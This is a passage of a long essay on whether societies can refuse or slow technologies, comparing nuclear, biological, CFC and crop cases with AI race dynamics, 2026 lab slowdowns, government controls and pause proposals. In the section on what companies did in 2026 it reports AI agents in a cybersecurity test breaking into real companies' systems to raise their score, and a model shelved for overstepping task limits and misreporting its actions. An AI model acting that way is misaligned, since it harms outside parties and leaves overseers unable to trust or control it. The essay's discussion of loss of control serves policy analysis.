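Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear power and human cloning as exceptions that their rule can explain. They are probably right about cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has shown that cloning a person would be safe, and a country that did it would wait some twenty years for the clone to grow up. Nuclear power is harder to explain. Coal and gas can replace it, as they point out, but countries that resisted it gave up an estimated $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, according to *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies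 the future of AI.

### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had already been approved by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes this partly to regulators' incentives, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something good.

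Restraint on nuclear power partly sustained itself. Until around 1970, each doubling of capacity lowered the cost of new plants. Then regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High costs became another reason not to build.

In all three cases, AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone could have captured the gains. Geoengineering, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion of damage from global warming, but the benefit would be spread over the whole world. This doesn't fully explain the restraint, because even at the highest cost and the lowest benefit, a country that received 1% of the benefit would break even. Most of the benefit is also decades away, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented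 much of the research that would show whether the method is safe. The taboo among scientists was strong, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", an early Soviet internet and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, because people forget the weapons that nobody built.

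Some of these cases are weaker than they look. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range are at least as good an explanation. He also cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but the shoguns only restricted guns, and villagers kept many to protect their crops from animals. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, a version of the essay for an online forum, Maas cautions that many of the cases need further study.

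### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, since they are far more powerful than any alternative. In March 1963, when four countries had them, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded. China tested a bomb in 1964. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson, then warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It expected that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and then perhaps Germany.

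By 1975 there were at most seven nuclear powers, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which had tested one device. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today. Of the six countries in the committee's chain reaction, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons, while Japan, Egypt and Germany did not. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that almost every other 1940s invention, such as radar and the jet engine, has spread worldwide. About two dozen countries keep some capacity to make a bomb as a hedge but have not made one.

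Most countries that stopped short of acquiring nuclear weapons did so before launching a programme. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one and ten had acquired weapons. So 14 countries stopped at exploration, and seven launched a programme without acquiring a weapon. According to Wellerstein, in *Nuclear proliferation*, South Africa, one of the ten, built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s.

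The forecasts went wrong partly because governments acted on them. The committee recommended a worldwide treaty, economic penalties that the United States could impose quickly, and protection for India if it promised not to build a bomb. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, but it can't explain the result by itself. According to Bunk's excerpt from the Asterisk article, the treaty had no effective verification at first, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out.

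Pressure from the superpowers mattered at least as much. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes the spread of nuclear weapons as the result of dealings between suppliers, buyers and the "thwarters" that blocked sales, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union. Civilian nuclear power, which the committee saw as a danger, may even have helped limit the spread. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that it makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover and sanctions more damaging to the country that runs it. Some governments have also used force. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

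This restraint has lasted for more than half a century, but it could still fail. SIPRI reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May, for the third time in a row, a conference to review the non-proliferation treaty ended without an agreed document.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Its members gave up a cheap but not very dependable way to kill many people. Germs take days to act, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its officials had reason to fear that a cheap alternative would mainly help poorer countries.

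The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system, and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001.

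This is strong evidence that a ban can fail if nobody can check compliance, but weaker evidence that countries which decline a weapon fall behind. The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades and gained no visible advantage over the United States, partly because a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. The American renunciation has lasted 57 years.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs. They later agreed to end almost all production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest.

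The Montreal Protocol held because governments changed the financial incentives. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the switch to substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements. If a country saved $20 million a year by continuing to use CFCs but lost $50 million in trade, it would be better off joining.

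Cheating was also easy to detect, because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon fell. But good substitutes for CFCs arrived within a few years, so we can learn little from this case about technologies that have no substitutes.

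### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and did not resume until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the delay in 2006. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

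Farmers may have given up a large advantage. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that these crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with bigger gains in developing countries. The loss to Europe as a whole was small, because farming makes up less than 2% of the EU's output. Even a 22% rise in everything farms produce would add less than 0.5% to the EU's total.

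Subsidies and tariffs protected farmers from competitors who used the new seeds, and many consumers didn't want the products. Europe refused to grow the crops but kept some of the benefit by importing millions of tonnes of modified soya for its animals. The refusal is also weakening, because EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

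### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Size and speed of advantage | Substitutes | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, immediate | An ally's weapons | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, immediate | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Dozens of states | Hard | Most states abstain, but the Soviet Union cheated |
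| CFCs | Moderate, immediate | Good within a few years | Dozens of countries | Easy | Almost gone |
| Modified crops in the EU | Large for some farmers, small for the economy | Ordinary crops, imports | Most countries | Easy | Little cultivation |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, slow | Coal, gas, renewables | Dozens of countries | Very easy | Much slower growth in some countries |
| Human cloning | Small, takes decades | Ordinary reproduction | Unknown | Hard | No confirmed case |
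| Spinning machines | Very large, within years | Hand spinning, far slower | Several countries | Hard | Spread about twenty years late |
| Strong encryption | Large for some users, immediate | Weaker encryption | Anyone with a computer | Very hard | Spread worldwide |

In these cases, how easy a technology is to detect predicts whether restraint succeeded better than the size of its advantage does. Restraint failed for spinning machines, encryption and the Soviet germ programme, which were all hard to detect. Most of the technologies that countries did restrain were easy to detect. Cloning is the exception, but few people wanted it.

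Detection can also get easier or harder. Allison and Herzog (2025) describe a race between technologies that help states hide nuclear programmes and technologies that reveal them.

But eight well-known cases can't establish how often restraint works. AI Impacts looked for successes and Barnett and colleagues looked mostly for failures, so their combined lists aren't a representative sample. Estimating the rate of multiple discovery from a list of multiple discoveries has the same weakness.

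### What would count against the thesis?

Drago's complaint that the thesis is unfalsifiable would be fair if its defenders dismissed every success in the table by saying the advantage must have been too small. Maas describes a similar habit among people who study weapons. They tend to assume that a state abandoned a project because it realised the project would never work, and that it would otherwise have raced to finish it. Maas warns in *No True Scotland* that choosing evidence this way can make a theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

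Researchers could estimate the advantage independently by giving experts only what people knew when they made the decision, disguising the technology where possible, and asking how much it would add to output or military strength and how soon. They would also have to set a threshold beforehand. Suppose the thesis covers any technology that would at least double a country's military strength, or the output of a major industry, within ten years, and that has no substitute nearly as good. This excludes CFCs, modified crops, cloning and nuclear power, but includes spinning machines and nuclear weapons. Spinning machines spread, as the thesis predicts, but most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, so the claim that no society can refuse such a technology is false.

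Barnett and colleagues could answer that nobody prevented nuclear weapons from being built. The United States built them within about three years of starting in earnest, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. Japan and Germany can do without their own because the American arsenal protects them. The countries that enforced the restraint kept their own weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia has since invaded it twice. On this view, strong countries impose restraint on weaker ones, and there is still no example of every capable country forgoing an overwhelming advantage.

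This is a good reply, but it supports only the narrower claim that somebody will build the technology. Their forecast requires more, because if only a few countries automate their economies, people elsewhere will still do much of the world's work. Not every country that abstained had a nuclear ally to protect it, either. Egypt did not, and South Africa dismantled its bombs when its leaders no longer thought they needed them. The value of even the most powerful weapon depends on a country's situation, which diplomacy can change.

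A stronger point for their side is that automation, unlike a bomb, could make an economy grow faster. If full automation raised a country's growth to 10% a year while a country that refused it grew by 3%, the first country's economy would nearly double relative to the second's in ten years and grow about sevenfold relative to it in thirty. No abstainer in the table has faced a disadvantage that compounds like that. But if automation added only one percentage point to growth, the gap after ten years would be about 10%, which a country might well accept.

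### Where AI falls

AI does badly on most of these criteria. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is less "excludable" than nuclear technology, meaning that it is harder for those who have it to keep it from others, and that most of its uses will probably be commercial. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) similarly argues that development is spread across tens of companies and countries. Maas adds that governments found it easier to abandon projects that would take many years and earn nothing along the way, whereas AI already earns money at each stage. The taboo on geoengineering research worked while the field was small, but many people have already built careers on AI.

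Detection is more mixed. A nuclear power station is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The largest data centres are easy to find because they need enormous amounts of electricity and specialised chips that few companies can make, but inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. A finished model is much harder to control, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more, as with encryption software. AI Impacts also warns that even the level of control countries achieved over nuclear power might be inadequate if a single powerful system could endanger everyone.

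Full automation should be easier to refuse than AI in general, because a country that refused it could still use AI tools. How much it lost by refusing would depend on how far agents outperform people with good tools, which will differ from job to job. A government could keep people in teaching or nursing without losing much, and it could easily check whether schools and hospitals complied. Checking would be much harder in software, where a foreign company could deliver the same program without revealing whether a person had worked on it.

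## Can companies and governments slow or redirect AI now?

A government that can't tell whether people or agents wrote a foreign company's software would also struggle to tell whether that company had slowed its research. Rival AI labs have the same difficulty with each other. In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for government support for an international effort to control the speed of automated AI research. They needed help because the labs face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

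### Why a lab won't slow down alone

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100 to whichever gets there first. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize, and a winner that raced has a 40% chance. If both labs behave the same way, each wins half the time. If only one of them races, it wins 90% of the time. Their average payoffs are:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
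|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 45 each | A gets 9, B gets 54 |
| Lab A races | A gets 54, B gets 9 | 30 each |

Lab A earns more by racing whether Lab B is careful (54 instead of 45) or races too (30 instead of 9), and the same is true of B. So both race and earn 30 each, though each would earn 45 if both were careful. The chance of disaster is 40% when both race, compared with 10% when both are careful. If only A is careful, the chance is still 37%, because B nearly always wins.

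When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June 2026, it similarly said that all the leading labs would have to take part and that they would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The reason, according to a commentary from Fudan University, is that a lab that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer.

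### Races with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

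A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when:

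s = μ/(n × e)

So teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or hate them more. They take more precautions when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If the formula gives more than 1, they take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

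| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams also increase the danger at these settings, but can reduce it at others. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, the winner of a crowded race is probably a strong team that had no need to take risks. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

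The model assumes that every precaution slows development, which is too pessimistic. Some precautions, such as stopping agents from tampering with their tests, make a product more useful. The model also covers only one race and leaves out agreements between teams. But its result about information is worrying for real labs, because they advertise their benchmark scores and so know fairly well how close their rivals are.

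Countries face a similar problem. Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition drives long-run patterns in technology, because societies that adopt more powerful methods grow, conquer others or find imitators, and so those methods spread whether or not people like them. This competition constrains a country more when its rivals are strong. Japan's rulers could keep out most foreign trade and technology for two centuries while no strong power threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and industry within about fifty years.

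### What would change the game

Penalties change the payoffs. In the two-lab example, a fine of 10 for racing lowers the payoff from racing against a careful rival to 44, just below the 45 from being careful. Two labs that trust each other will then both be careful. If they don't trust each other, they will still both race, because the payoff against a racing rival is 20 from racing and only 9 from being careful. The fine has to exceed 21 before being careful is better whatever the other lab does.

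So if the fine is small, the outcome depends on whether each lab can check what the other is doing. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they could verify the lab's safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

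Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist David Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also notes that Amodei was worried about the race but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The payoff table supports Karpf's point about penalties, because even if evaluators prove that B is careful, A still gains by racing if it faces no penalty. Evaluators should also limit what they disclose, since Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that telling rivals how careful a lab is may help, while telling them how close it is to a breakthrough may not.

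Labs can also punish each other if they expect to compete again. If the table describes one generation of models, each lab could stay careful until it learns that the other has raced, then always race. A lab that races first would gain 9 in that generation and lose 15 in each later one. Staying careful is the better choice if the chance of another generation is at least 37.5% each time. If it takes two generations to discover that a rival is racing, the chance must be at least 61%. Faster detection therefore makes agreements more stable even without a regulator. But a lab that expects the next generation to decide everything has no reason to fear later punishment.

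Liability is another kind of penalty. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls for strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which means their developers would be liable even if they took care. He would exempt more limited systems to encourage companies to build those instead, so the proposal would redirect AI as well as slow it. Amodei prefers liability for developers that fail to take reasonable care, alongside regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

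The example suggests why. If the winner has to pay 30 for a disaster, two labs that trust each other will both be careful. Without trust, the payment has to be about 111, more than the whole prize, to make care the better choice. A company can't pay more than it has, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters.

The concentrated supply of chips makes limits on AI easier to enforce. Aguirre would limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and argues that governments could enforce this through the handful of companies that make specialised chips. Those companies in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reports that people in the industry find ASML's lead surprisingly hard to match, and suggests that doing so might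 take well over a decade.

### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of two companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to try to get a higher score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that it paused work on its most capable models. OpenAI had a further reason for caution in August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

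Anthropic also slowed down temporarily that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Amodei then published his September essay. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported it, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. A lab can easily voice support in public, so its later actions are better evidence than its statements.

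Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its task and one of whether it reported what it had done. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and released a more capable successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer. The decision also redirected development if the successor behaves better on those two tests.

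Anthropic went further in November. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

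*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. By that measure, Anthropic risked between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over Chinese models.

But giving up six weeks in a race doesn't mean that dangerous AI arrives six weeks later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's figures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

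| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work (for a 60–90-day wait) | 126 days |

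The pretraining delay has so little effect because engineers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and a run that starts in January can use those improvements. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model, but researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is a little too low. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since both come from one model.

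The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he judges that Amodei has offered to slow down to 85 km/h.

Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work may matter more than its delay of pretraining. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other safety projects. The transfer changes what gets invented, and its effects could last after pretraining resumes.

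Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence against the idea that markets make any delay too expensive to consider.

Amodei also thinks competition can spread caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, whose success also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to move faster as well as to be more careful, which is a bad trade if even the most careful lab isn't careful enough.

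Labs' written safety rules mostly allow them to do less if their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because stopping alone might leave less careful developers in the lead.

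These clauses resemble the strategy of staying careful until a rival races. They can discourage a lab from being the first to cut corners, but one careless lab can also release all the others from their rules. But the rules don't force anyone to race. Anthropic chose to wait in November without any promise that its rivals would wait too.

### What governments did in 2026

A government can bind all the labs in its territory at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any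 licensing requirement.

This delayed Anthropic's customers by 19 days and didn't stop the company from training other models. But it showed that a government can quickly take a leading lab's best products off the market, which is evidence that the industry can be steered. According to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November, officials would not disclose how the system worked. This secrecy was a weakness because labs can't trust that a rule restrains their rivals if they don't know what the rule is.

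Chip controls target foreign labs. Chinese companies had been getting round earlier limits by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

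That would be a much longer delay than any American lab has imposed on itself. The controls also redirect Chinese development towards domestic chips. DeepSeek said Huawei's chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). The controls are therefore unlikely to prevent China from developing advanced AI, and they become less effective as Huawei's chips improve.

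It is less clear whether the controls make the race safer. A longer American lead gives American labs more time to be careful, if they use it for that. But the controls may also increase enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% both with five teams at an enmity of 0.5 and with two teams at an enmity of 1, so the extra enmity cancels the benefit of having fewer teams.

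International agreement is at a much earlier stage. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The proposal has not yet delayed, redirected or prevented anything. The independent checks would probably be its most useful part, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, and neither can easily verify what the other's labs are doing.

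On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would prevent some AI development altogether, which no lab or government did in 2026. It would need much stronger enforcement than a delay, because a lab that broke it could gain far more than six weeks.

### Changing the order of inventions

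Delay may be worth more if people use the time to build protection. Bostrom made a general case for this in 2002, calling it differential technological development. He thought people probably could not prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

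Suppose a tool for designing dangerous viruses would arrive in five years and a reliable way to stop such viruses in seven. People would be exposed for two years. Delaying the tool by a year and speeding up the defence by a year would close the gap, although both inventions would still arrive. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that the same technologies eventually arrive, the order in which they arrive would still matter a great deal.

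Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a detailed critique of the idea, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He thinks a ban, like a lock, is worth having even if it won't stop everyone determined to get past it. He also thinks a technology's commercial potential can change. For example, opponents of nuclear power never won an outright ban, but they made some reactor designs so expensive to pursue that companies barely explored them.

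Nielsen's main objection is that people can't agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. A vaccine can become a weapon if a government gives it only to its own side. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, and listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. Few people who use the term today would apply it to building superintelligence.

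AI safety research has the same ambiguity. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a way to make AI do what people want. The method also made chatbots useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which brought more money into the AI race. Protecting model weights from theft is more clearly protective, since it does little to make models more capable. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups keep re-evaluating what counts as protective, which seems wise for the projects that the 100 Anthropic employees have joined.

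### Is it time to pause?

The longest delay in the estimates above is about five months. Amodei hopes slowing down might add a year or two, which he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. Some researchers therefore want a pause in AI development.

Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that labs should pause soon (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the most powerful system midway through its development, and an American lab that then saw its models going wrong would be unable to pause for safety without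 losing the race.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects people to lose control of AI within a few years unless companies slow down substantially. His colleague Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential. Amodei still opposes a halt, partly because he believes people can build powerful AI safely.

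Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Mechanize essay who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance that self-reinforcing AI research produces extreme superintelligence in the next three years at 10–20%, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. One argument in the discussion is that people who paused now still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

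That argument is strongest if a country can sustain a pause only once. If Erdil's odds are right, a one-year pause starting today would probably end long before the dangerous period, and voters who had seen nothing happen might refuse a second one. But a 10–20% chance is large enough that waiting for clearer signs could be disastrous. Patel found that the two agreed on more than he had expected, including that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

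Dan Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. At a conference in November, he said that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that companies had blocked them for years (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). His proposed pause would allow narrow systems, such as models that predict protein shapes, and labs could keep selling access to existing models while making them safer. It would therefore redirect work as well as stop some of it. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

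How far Hodak is right depends on how long the pause lasts. At first, inspectors would only need to watch a few enormous data centres. But if better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years and about 100 in ten. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses. Governments could slow this by also restricting research on algorithms, as Christiano's proposal would do inside the labs. But to enforce that everywhere, they would have to monitor what researchers write and discuss, which is more intrusive than inspecting buildings.

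A pause with a clear end would avoid much of this difficulty. Christiano's pause would end once labs could keep their models and secrets safe, which outside experts could test by trying to steal them.

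## Does human control weaken as AI does more of the work?

A pause in AI development would require people who still have the power to order it. Even if the autonomy thesis is false today, it could become true as machines make more of the decisions, because it would matter less which people are in charge. A society could become harder to steer in this way without anyone intending it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues in detail that human control is likely to weaken as AI does more of the work. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because none of them can function without people, and that AI could end that dependence. The argument doesn't require AI to rebel or to improve suddenly.

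### Why institutions need people

People control large institutions in two ways. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit control comes from being needed, since an institution that ruins the people it depends on will usually suffer too. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

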